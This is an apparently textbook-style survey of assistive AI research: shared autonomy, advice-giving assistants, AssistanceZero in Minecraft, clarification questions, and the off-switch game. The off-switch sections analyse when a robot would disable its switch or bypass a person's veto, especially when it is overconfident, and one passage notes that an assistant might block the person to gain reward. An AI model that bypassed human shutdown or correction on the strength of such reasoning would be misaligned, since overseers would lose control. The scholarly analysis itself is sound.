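In a user study, people used a joystick to pick up objects with a robot arm, both with hindsight optimisation and with predict-then-blend. They finished faster and gave less input with hindsight optimisation, but their opinions of the two systems were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and staying in control.

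### The nearest acceptable action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), build the person's control into the rule for choosing actions. Their assistant doesn't take the action with the highest value. It takes the one closest to the person's input among those that are good enough. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how good that is. If Q′ is an action's value measured from the worst available action, and a* is the best action, then an action is acceptable when

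Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) · Q′(s, a*)

Suppose a pilot can steer hard left (worth 10), straight (9), right (4) or hard right (0), and pushes the stick to the right. With α at 0, the assistant ignores this and goes hard left. With α at 0.2, any action worth at least 8 is acceptable, and the assistant goes straight because that is the acceptable action closest to the pilot's input. With α at 0.7, the threshold falls to 3, so the assistant goes right, as the pilot asked.

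At the middle setting, the assistant gives up 1 out of 10 by its own estimate, but the craft still responds to the stick, so the pilot can see the effect of a push and correct it. Reddy and colleagues describe this as preserving the user's feedback control loop. The setting also offers some protection if the estimate is wrong, because the pilot's input keeps moving the outcome towards what she wants.

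Unlike the robot in most assistance games, this assistant receives some reward information. Reddy and colleagues split the reward into known terms, which the software computes in every situation, and a final signal from the user about whether the task succeeded. With this split, the assistant needs less practice with people during training. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes tests with human participants on the game Lunar Lander, simulated navigation and landing a quadcopter.

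A person who sees the robot depart from her input may wonder what it is trying to do. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* tested a robot that communicates its intent. An in-person user study compared three versions: one learned from people's input but gave no explicit feedback, one communicated its intent without changing how it learned, and one communicated its intent and adjusted how it learned. The results suggest that the third version improved both people's performance and their opinion of the robot. Someone who can see what the robot intends may steer differently, so the robot has to interpret her input differently.

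### Advice she can refuse

An assistant can also leave every action to the person and only make suggestions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) studies this for tasks the person has never done, such as designing a house for a new client, so the assistant has no earlier behaviour to learn from. At each step it suggests an action, sees what the person does and updates its belief about what she wants.

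In the model, she first uses the noisily rational rule to pick the best action she can think of. She then uses the same rule, with a separate reliability β₂, to choose between that action and the suggested one. When β₂ is 2.2, she accepts 90% of suggestions that are better than her own plan by 1 and 10% of those that are worse by 1.

Bad advice does little damage because she usually rejects it. Suppose a suggestion is better than her plan by 1 with probability p and otherwise worse by 1, and she judges it correctly with probability 0.9. Advising her is then worth 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1 on average, while carrying out the suggestion without asking is worth 2p − 1. Acting without her is better only when p is above 0.9, her own reliability. At p = 0.6, the advice is worth 0.5 and the action 0.2. Her response to advice also gives the assistant evidence about what she wants.

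But a refusal doesn't always mean dislike. In one of De Peuter and Kaski's two simulated tasks, the person plans a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that took every refusal as dislike would misjudge how much these people wanted to see a museum across town. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers the bias along with the preferences. After 11 interactions, it did significantly better than versions that assumed everyone had the bias or nobody did.

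De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with several forms of automation. One watched the person for a while and then took over, as in IRL. Another first asked her to compare pairs of trips. A third, partial automation, acted by default but handed a step back to her when it was too uncertain. They consider this third method representative of the approaches of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues. Over 75 simulated trips, advice beat all of them from the 18th interaction onward. An assistant that could both advise and change the plan itself beat them from the eighth, because it didn't need her to make every change.

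The other task was to manage stocks of three products over 50 steps, with uncertain demand. Simulated people could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about sales. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs.

| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| Watch 10 steps, then automate | 165.6 |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
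| Automation that knows the true reward | 187.6 |

Advice alone came within about 1% of an automated system that knew exactly what the person wanted. But she had to make all 50 decisions herself, and the totals don't include that effort. When De Peuter and Kaski compared methods at low levels of human effort, automating from the start using only the prior did best. Advice plus automation led from the 19th interaction until the 50th, when advice alone overtook it. A person who wants to avoid the work could reasonably prefer a method with a lower total.

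De Peuter and Kaski think the main reason for the advantage is that the person ignores bad advice, whereas bad automated actions take effect. They found only small differences in how well the methods inferred the reward. All the methods became overconfident because none could represent every possible reward function, and late in an episode their estimates had low uncertainty but large errors. This is a problem for partial automation because a robot that is confidently wrong has no reason to hand back control. The person can still reject suggestions from an equally overconfident adviser.

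That protection is built into the simulated people, who were likely to reject bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could make a person follow bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them. They did not test what happens when the model of the person is wrong, though they expect no model of a human to be perfect.

### Saying nothing

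In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) explicitly give the assistant the option of doing nothing. Their simulated user starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top is the right one, and she has to remember which arm it is until she gets there. At each step, she forgets what she saw with some probability.

Users with different forgetting rates behave differently even though they all want the same thing. A user with a perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. One with a forgetting rate of 40% looks more than once before setting off, and one with a rate of 70% sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. A user who forgets everything immediately doesn't look and turns at random. The assistant can therefore estimate the forgetting rate from a user's movements, and after 45 steps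 the average error of its estimate had fallen by 90%.

This assistant already knows where the goal is but has to find out whether the user needs help. It can do nothing, remind her of what she saw for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. In an illustrative example, the correct arm gives a reward of 0.7, and a user who has forgotten guesses right half the time. At the final turn, a reminder that always works raises the expected reward by 0.35 times the probability that she has forgotten. If the penalty for a reminder is 0.05, the assistant should do nothing unless that probability is above about 14%.

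The trained assistant behaved roughly this way. It rarely intervened for users with forgetting rates of 30% or less. It gave many more reminders and suggestions to users with rates between 40% and 80%, often just before the final turn. For users at 90% or above, it relied more on direct suggestions, because they would forget a reminder almost immediately.

Staying quiet early on may also help the assistant learn. If the user turns back to check the room, she reveals that she has forgotten, and a reminder would have removed her reason to check. Zhu and colleagues don't measure how much of the assistant's restraint comes from this benefit and how much from the penalty for giving a hint.

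## Minecraft: an assistant trained to build alongside a person

A robot can keep a probability for each of three pie fillings or four recipes, but not for every possible house design. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, where players place and break cubic blocks. Only the person can see the design. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. If every design were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,300 bits. A single human choice supplies only a small part of that, so the assistant has to do most of its work with only partial information about the goal.

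The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The designs come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, and the tests use houses that were not used in the assistant's training.

Both players receive the same reward, the drop in the number of placements and removals still needed to finish the house. A correct block adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, no matter who places it. Rewards lose 5% of their value with each step of delay, so the assistant gains by getting correct blocks in place sooner. The reward doesn't account for the person's effort, so any work the assistant saves them is a by-product.

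### A belief inside the search

Exact planning over beliefs can work with a handful of recipes but not with this many designs, so Laidlaw and colleagues adapted AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves, guided by a neural network. The search depends on predicting what follows each move and how valuable the move is. In the building game, both depend on the hidden design, which determines what the person does next and which blocks are correct.

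The AssistanceZero network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs: the actions it recommends, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, and the probability of each action the person might take next. To choose an action, the assistant repeats these steps:

1. Starting from the current history h, it picks the action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c·π(a | h)·√N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of earlier simulations, π is the network's recommendation, and N counts visits. The second term favours recommended actions that the search has rarely tried.
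2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It adds both actions to the history, runs the network on the longer history and computes the expected reward from the predicted design.
4. It continues until it reaches a history that is new to the search. There the network's estimate of future reward stands in for the rest of the game, and the search updates the averages along the path.

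After 100 such simulations in training, or 20 when playing with people, the assistant favours the actions it visited most often.

The network learns to predict the design without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. Training compares its predictions with the true design and penalises it for giving the true blocks low probability. A network that minimised this penalty perfectly would output the correct Bayesian probability for each location, assuming the person behaves like the simulated one it trained with. These separate probabilities are enough to score an action because the reward is a sum over locations, much as the office-supply robot needed only the mean of its belief.

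The plan accounts for the value of human actions in step 3, where each simulated human action changes the predicted design further down the tree. The search can therefore assign value to waiting for an informative action. Hindsight optimisation can't do this, because it assumes that all uncertainty vanishes after one step. But 100 simulations explore only a short way into a game of up to 1,500 steps and more than 20,000 nominal actions, so the search has to rely on the network's estimate for most of the long-term value.

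The calculation scores the person's action with the belief after that action, because her choice is evidence about the design, but scores the assistant's action with the belief before it, because the assistant chose without seeing the design. The network also receives a record of who last changed each location, so it can tell the person's blocks from its own guesses.

### Where the simulated person comes from

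The network learns what human actions mean from a simulated person, so it can learn only that person's habits. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of this person. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently. They trained three others to imitate recordings of five people over 18 games, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search to find moves that are both human-like and productive.

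The table shows the two reinforcement-learning models and the best imitation and piKL models. Prediction error is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the actions of a person building alone.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
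| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | n/a | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the imitation model typically gave the person's real action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model gave it about one in 200,000, which is lower than uniform guessing among all 20,000 actions would give. The PPO model approximates the noisily rational human of earlier sections, so the result counts against using that model unchanged for a task this large.

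Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reinforcement-learning models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. The imitation model predicted people's actions slightly better than piKL but built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. This fits Milli and Dragan's warning that the model that best predicts actions is not necessarily the best one for learning goals.

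The piKL model plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so the simulated person is close to the literal human of the block game. The recordings with a helper may still have given it some habits of working with one. The assistant therefore learned to interpret people's actions mostly from a simulated person who wasn't trying to teach it.

### Comparisons in simulation

The first comparison was with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. Each assistant worked with a simulated person, trained by imitation, on 1,000 test houses.

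| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | n/a |
| PPO, basic | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Early in training, the clearest signal for PPO is that placing blocks at random loses points, so it learns to do almost nothing. It has to learn to predict the design and act on that prediction at the same time, from a reward that also depends on the person's actions. The best PPO version received reward only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may get more reward by stopping the person from acting and doing the work itself.

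AssistanceZero did just as well when it followed the network's recommendations without any search during the test (80.2% complete and 158 human actions), so its lead comes from training and not from extra computation during play. In a separate test, the full version built 25.2% of the house, while a version without memory scored −0.6% because its mistakes slightly outweighed its correct blocks.

A second comparison used the piKL person and two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict a person's building actions by training on 10,000 simulated games with the design hidden, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The second was the same network after supervised fine-tuning to imitate the expert human helper.

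| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| With fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Fine-tuning used only nine games of expert help, though the researchers searched 540 combinations of settings to get the most out of them. The table shows that imitation fails with this little data, but not whether it would fail with much more. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare against full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply here because people can't easily judge a single step to the left or right.

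### Sixteen people and their houses

Sixteen participants each built one house five times: once for practice, then once each alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of the last four varied between participants, who didn't know which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than when building alone (p < 0.05). On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0 (90% confidence intervals between ±0.3 and ±0.5).

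The project page for *AssistanceZero* shows a person outlining the foundation of a house and the assistant starting to dig inside the outline. Like making the pie crust, this work requires little knowledge of the design. Later, the assistant watches the person begin the roof and then continues it while the person works elsewhere. Final decorations depend on details that the assistant can't guess from the rest of the house.

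In a third example, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the others. Participants singled out this ability to learn from one or two corrections. But these are selected examples, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how often each behaviour occurs or how the assistant divides its time between watching and building.

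### What the assistant loses by building

Assistants in these experiments did about a quarter of the building. Laidlaw and colleagues measured completion, human actions and the assistant's share of the building. They didn't report how accurately the network predicted the unbuilt parts of the house over time, or whether its predictions got worse as the assistant placed more of the blocks.

The network's outputs would make this easy to test. One could run the same simulated person and house twice, once with an active assistant and once with an idle one, and compare the probabilities the network gives to the true blocks after the same number of human actions. The comparison should include only locations still unbuilt in both runs, since an active assistant could otherwise look well informed just because more of the house is already built.

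Takeover could increase or decrease how much the assistant learns from the person. An assistant that finishes a wall doesn't see the person build it, but it may have had little left to learn about the wall. The person moves on to the roof, where the assistant may learn more from each choice. Takeover would then direct human effort to the parts the assistant knows least about. But if the assistant misjudges the wall and the person doesn't notice, it loses the evidence that would have corrected it.

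Minecraft is a forgiving place to take that risk. Suppose the assistant gives probability p to a block belonging at some empty location, and the person will get there in ten steps, either to place the missing block or to remove a wrong one. By the game's scoring, acting now instead of waiting gains

(2p − 1)(1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.4·(2p − 1)

so acting pays whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.8 it gains 0.24. The assistant also still gets evidence, because the person's removal of a wrong block is as clear as a placement would have been. This calculation, which isn't from the paper, leaves out what her own placement would have revealed about neighbouring blocks. It also depends on her noticing the mistake and being able to undo it in one action. The robot that was 95% sure of option A had no such safeguard, since nobody could reverse its choice or show it that it was wrong.

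### An earlier pair that learned together

Six years earlier, in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) had trained an assistant jointly with a simulated person so that each could adapt to the other. The two moved around a five-by-five grid for ten steps and collected objects of two kinds. Each object of one kind earned 1 point and each of the other lost 1, but only the simulated person knew which kind was which. In one version the person's moves carried no penalty, and in another each move subtracted 0.4 points.

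| Average reward | Her moves are free | Her moves cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| She works alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With the assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant that knows the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Part earned by the assistant | 1.3 | 3.2 |

When the human's moves were penalised, the assistant did almost all the collecting, yet its ignorance of the target reduced the pair's reward by only 0.4. The target is one of two possibilities, so one informative move is enough to identify it. The assistant could even infer the target from her staying still, because the pair had learned in training what that meant. In a version where each player saw only neighbouring cells, the assistant followed her until her actions revealed the target, then went off to collect on its own.

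Woodward and colleagues also tested the assistant with ten people, who each played 20 games with it and 20 without. They scored 4.2 on average with the assistant and 3.8 without it. In 12% of the assisted games, the assistant misread the person and consistently collected the wrong objects. Excluding those games raises the assisted average to 4.7, about the same as the 4.6 that assistants reached with their training partners. This comparison favors the human participants because it excludes failures only from their games, but it suggests that their scores suffered mainly because the assistant misread them, not because the two got in each other's way. An assistant and a partner trained together develop shared conventions that a new person may not know. AssistanceZero avoids part of this problem because its simulated person is based on recordings of people and fixed before the assistant is trained.

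### Asking a question or going ahead

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with messages as actions and a language model playing the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model estimate the value of information while it works, with no extra training. Their system, REVOIR, lists possible meanings of an ambiguous request and weights them. It then simulates the user's answers to several questions, and asks the best question only if the expected improvement in its response is worth the extra exchange. If the user can correct a response afterwards, REVOIR counts the information from that correction toward the value of responding immediately.

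On a set of ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when the simulated user could correct its answers. With the highest allowance for message length, it asked 5.57 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could object, it asked 2.58 and received 1.27 corrections. With the lowest allowance, questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, but questions and corrections together came to 2.24. A version that aimed for information gain instead of better answers asked 9.06 questions in the first setting and scored slightly lower, 0.536 against 0.553 on a scale from 0 to 1.

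Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on household tasks with hidden preferences. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with about 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting work, so the test does not measure the advantage that the kitchen robot gained by making the crust first.

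All these users were simulated, and a check with nine annotators suggests that real people correct less. The annotators would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and most of those 10 conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. An assistant that acts first and waits for corrections may therefore assume that a person approved a mistake they didn't notice.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested their assistant with people. They hid details from image descriptions and rewarded a small language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% for the untrained model. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so training improved the model's questions rather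 than its guesses.

In the study, 76 participants described a picture in 456 rounds and answered questions for as long as they liked. They gave an average of 2.81 answers per round to the trained assistant and 4.90 to the untrained one, but the trained assistant's questions improved the final description about twice as much, as measured by similarity to the reference text. Rounds with the trained assistant took 440 seconds instead of 534, although the exchanges contained more words. Because the participants decided when to stop, the study shows that the assistant learned what to ask but doesn't test whether it learned when to act. In simulations where the trained models decided when to stop, they tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail.

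The value of asking before acting also depends on how much harm a wrong action could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether coding agents account for this when given incomplete instructions for managing software systems. The agents asked more often as the user's intended target became less clear, but not as the potential damage grew.

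## The off-switch game: when to leave a decision to the person

A robot choosing between asking and going ahead needs to weigh how sure it is, how much harm a mistake would do and how far it can trust the answer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a model with a single decision, which includes all three factors, to study when a machine would let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. A robot that serves a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know may reason differently.

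*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game describes any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to someone else.

### Three moves

The robot has one action in mind, which is worth U to the person. U may be positive or negative. She knows its value, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

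- It can act at once, which is worth U. This covers disabling the switch and any other way of bypassing her.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The game ends there, so unlike in a stream of orders, her decision can't help with later ones. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study a version in which the robot may know things she doesn't.

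Without her, the best the robot can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. A rational person lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from leaving the decision to the person is never negative. If U is the action's value to her, max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot would otherwise have acted, the gain is the average harm that her veto prevents. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, the gain is the average benefit it would have missed. The gain is zero only if the robot is sure that the action isn't harmful, or sure that it isn't beneficial.

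The argument depends on the person's choice being connected to U. If the robot were switched off at random, independently of U, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of E[U], which is never more than the robot could get by choosing for itself.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about free evidence that I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. One can estimate a horse's chance of winning from its jockey alone, or from everything one knows about the race. If a probability is always relative to some evidence, both estimates are correct, and the puzzle is why one should use the second when betting. Good answered that someone who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well.

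Suppose an agent can choose an act now, or first make a free observation. Write g(k, j) for the probability of observing k multiplied by the expected utility of act j once k is known. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every possible observation, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side is larger unless the same act is best whatever the observation. This is why observing the person's choice once was worth nothing to the robot that was 95% sure of option A. The idea is older than Good's paper. Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he left unpublished.

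In the off-switch game, the robot observes the person's yes or no, then goes ahead or stops. If she is rational, a robot free to ignore her answer would follow it anyway, so learning from her and obeying her lead to the same action. Once she makes mistakes, a robot that learns from her answer but doesn't have to obey it may act against it.

### How often she can be wrong

Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. Waiting for a rational person to decide has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

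Now suppose that she decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e

which falls to 1.0 when e is about 39%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.1e, so the limit drops to about 7%.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Best it can do alone | Waiting for a rational person | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
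|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (off) | 2.0 | 40% |
| 60% | 0 (either) | 2.4 | 50% |
| 70% | 1.0 (act) | 2.8 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.0 (act) | 3.2 | 27% |
| 90% | 3.0 (act) | 3.6 | 14% |
| 95% | 3.5 (act) | 3.8 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 (act) | 3.96 | 1.5% |

The limit is highest at 60%, where acting and switching off have equal expected value for the robot, so it is worth asking anyone who is right more than half the time.

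If the robot would otherwise act, waiting for the person's decision makes a difference only when she says no. Waiting therefore helps if her no would also convince the robot that it should stop. If she is wrong 10% of the time and the robot was 70% sure that the action was good, her no lowers that belief to 21%, and going ahead would be worth −3.9 on average. If the robot was 95% sure, its belief falls only to 68%, as with options A and B. It still thinks she is more likely to have stopped a good action than a bad one, and going ahead would still be worth about 0.8 on average.

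Whether the robot should leave the decision to the person depends on both her error rate and the chance that the action is harmful. As the robot becomes more confident that its actions are good, she has fewer bad actions to catch but no fewer good ones to stop by mistake. An error rate of 10% is low compared with a 30% chance of harm but high compared with a 5% chance.

The size of the harm also affects whether the robot should wait. If a bad action is worth −60 instead of −6, a robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait even for a person who errs up to 44% of the time. The coding agents that asked no more often when the potential damage was greater did not account for this.

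### Toddlers and noisy judges

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain about U should wait only for a person who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by waiting. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

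For cases in between, they use the noisily rational model. The person lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

where a higher β again means a more reliable person (the original paper uses β for the inverse). If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The formula follows from a standard property of the normal distribution, that E[U·π(U)] = μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)].

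The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The other term is what it gains because her decisions aren't random. This gain is large when the robot is unsure about U and her decision depends strongly on U.

Suppose two robots each have a belief about U with a mean of 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first robot and 2 for the second. Waiting for a rational person gains the first robot 0.08 and the second 0.40. If the person instead misjudges U by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the first robot loses 0.02 by waiting, while the second still gains 0.32. Although she is equally reliable in both cases, only the second robot is uncertain enough about U that it should wait for her.

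### Any belief and five numbers

Wängberg and colleagues drop the assumptions that beliefs are normally distributed and that people err in the way the exponential formula describes. They model a person who errs as a rational player whose utility function sometimes reverses at random. With only two options, picking the wrong one is the same as picking the right one for the opposite preferences, so standard game theory applies.

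They conclude that five numbers are enough: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. Acting at once beats waiting when

P(good) × P(she stops it | good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she stops it | bad) × average loss

The condition printed in the paper cannot be satisfied because it contains a mistake. This version is derived from the payoffs and matches the limits in the table when the error rates are equal.

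A confident robot has reason to bypass a person who often stops good actions, but not one who approves bad actions too easily. In the constructed example at 70% confidence, suppose she never stops a good action but lets through nine out of ten bad ones. Waiting is still worth 1.18, against 1.0 for acting. If she instead stops every bad action and some good ones, waiting is better only when she stops fewer than 64% of the good ones. At 95% confidence, that limit falls to 8%.

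The calculation from the five numbers is slightly less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest, because it requires that the person's chance of erring not depend on how good a good action is or how bad a bad one is. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 7 with equal probability and she wrongly stops 20% of them. The average loss per good action is 0.8 if she errs equally often on both kinds, but only 0.2 if she errs only on those worth 1. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so for her the calculation understates the value of waiting.

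In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find it counterintuitive that this model treats an erring person as someone who minimises her own utility. They also object that the robot never learns her preferences. In their version, she first makes a set of choices, which the robot uses to estimate her utility function and the uncertainty of that estimate. They again find that deferring to a rational person is always worthwhile, and that a robot has reason to defer to a person who errs only if it has some uncertainty.

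They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred, however poor the estimate was. If asking has a downside, such a robot shouldn't wait even for a rational person, because by its estimate, asking brings no benefit.

Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has to choose between options she finds incomparable. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes she can rank them will take the reversal for irrationality. By the formulas above, it will then leave fewer decisions to her because it thinks she is less reliable.

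### Doubt has a price

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait, but too much of it lowers the value the robot produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy observation of the person's preferences. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty equals what a correct use of Bayes' rule would leave. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthens its incentive to wait, but the loss of value is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

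The constructed example shows the loss in both directions. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time.

- If actions like this are good 95% of the time but the robot is only 70% sure, it waits and earns 2.98 on average. It could have earned 3.5 by acting.
- If they are good 70% of the time but the robot is 95% sure, it acts and earns 1.0. It could have earned 1.88 by waiting.

A designer therefore needs the robot's confidence to be accurate, which is a more demanding requirement than making it humble.

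### When her answer misleads

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the off-switch game does not guarantee that a robot will defer. Neth starts with Stuart Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the hotel's value to her is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will say yes with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

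If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring 40.5. Rob should still ask, but only just. Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. Deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The cause might be a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. This objection denies only that Alice's answer always reveals what she prefers, and every assumption of Good's theorem still holds.

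The theorem doesn't show that Rob should defer, because deferring gives Alice control of the decision as well as giving Rob evidence. At ε = 2%, deferring is worth 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said. Hearing her answer does no harm, so the 0.3 lost by deferring comes from being bound by it.

A defender can reply that the robot should behave this way, because it shouldn't obey an answer it has good reason to think is wrong. The paper on the off-switch game already includes such a case in its example of the toddler in the car. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But the game was appealing because the robot would defer, so designers wouldn't need to write down the right reward function. If deference depends on the robot's prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which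 may be just as hard. The constructed example supports this point, since the overconfident robot should have waited for the person but its own calculation favored bypassing them.

Another possible reply is that such failures will be rare. Neth answers that people often send misleading signals about what they want, and that a single failure could be irreversible. Russell's example is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A larger possible loss does make a robot more willing to wait, which partly supports the reply. But whether the robot recognises that people might hate an orange sky, and how much they would hate it, again depends on its prior.

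Designers can also try to make the answers more reliable. If Alice errs 10% of the time and her errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to 2.8%, which is low enough for the robot that was 95% sure in the constructed example to leave the decision to her. Repeating the question would not help if she lies all three times, and every question takes up her time.

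### Agents that may not want to know

Neth also questions whether robots will value learning. Good's theorem guarantees this only for agents that maximise expected utility using precise probabilities and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that work with ranges of probabilities, sometimes do better, by their own standards, if they refuse free evidence. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sensible agent should allow for the possibility that it will update badly.

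In Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, a person called Ann can watch one toss of a coin with an unknown bias before she bets on the next. After a head, she ought to think another head has a probability of 2/3, which makes a bet that wins or loses 1 worth 1/3. But she gives probability ε to the possibility that she will overreact and become 90% sure of another head. She would then take a bet that wins 2 or loses 10, which by her present judgement is worth −2. Watching is worth

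(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

while betting without watching is worth 0. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is above 1/7, she should look away, even though the evidence is free and relevant.

One defence is that Good's theorem doesn't require exact updating. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem holds as long as an agent trusts its own future beliefs, meaning that if it learned it would later assign a claim probability x, it would assign that probability now. A robot can meet this condition if it expects to learn in some way it can't describe but regards as sound, though not if it expects to overreact, as Ann does.

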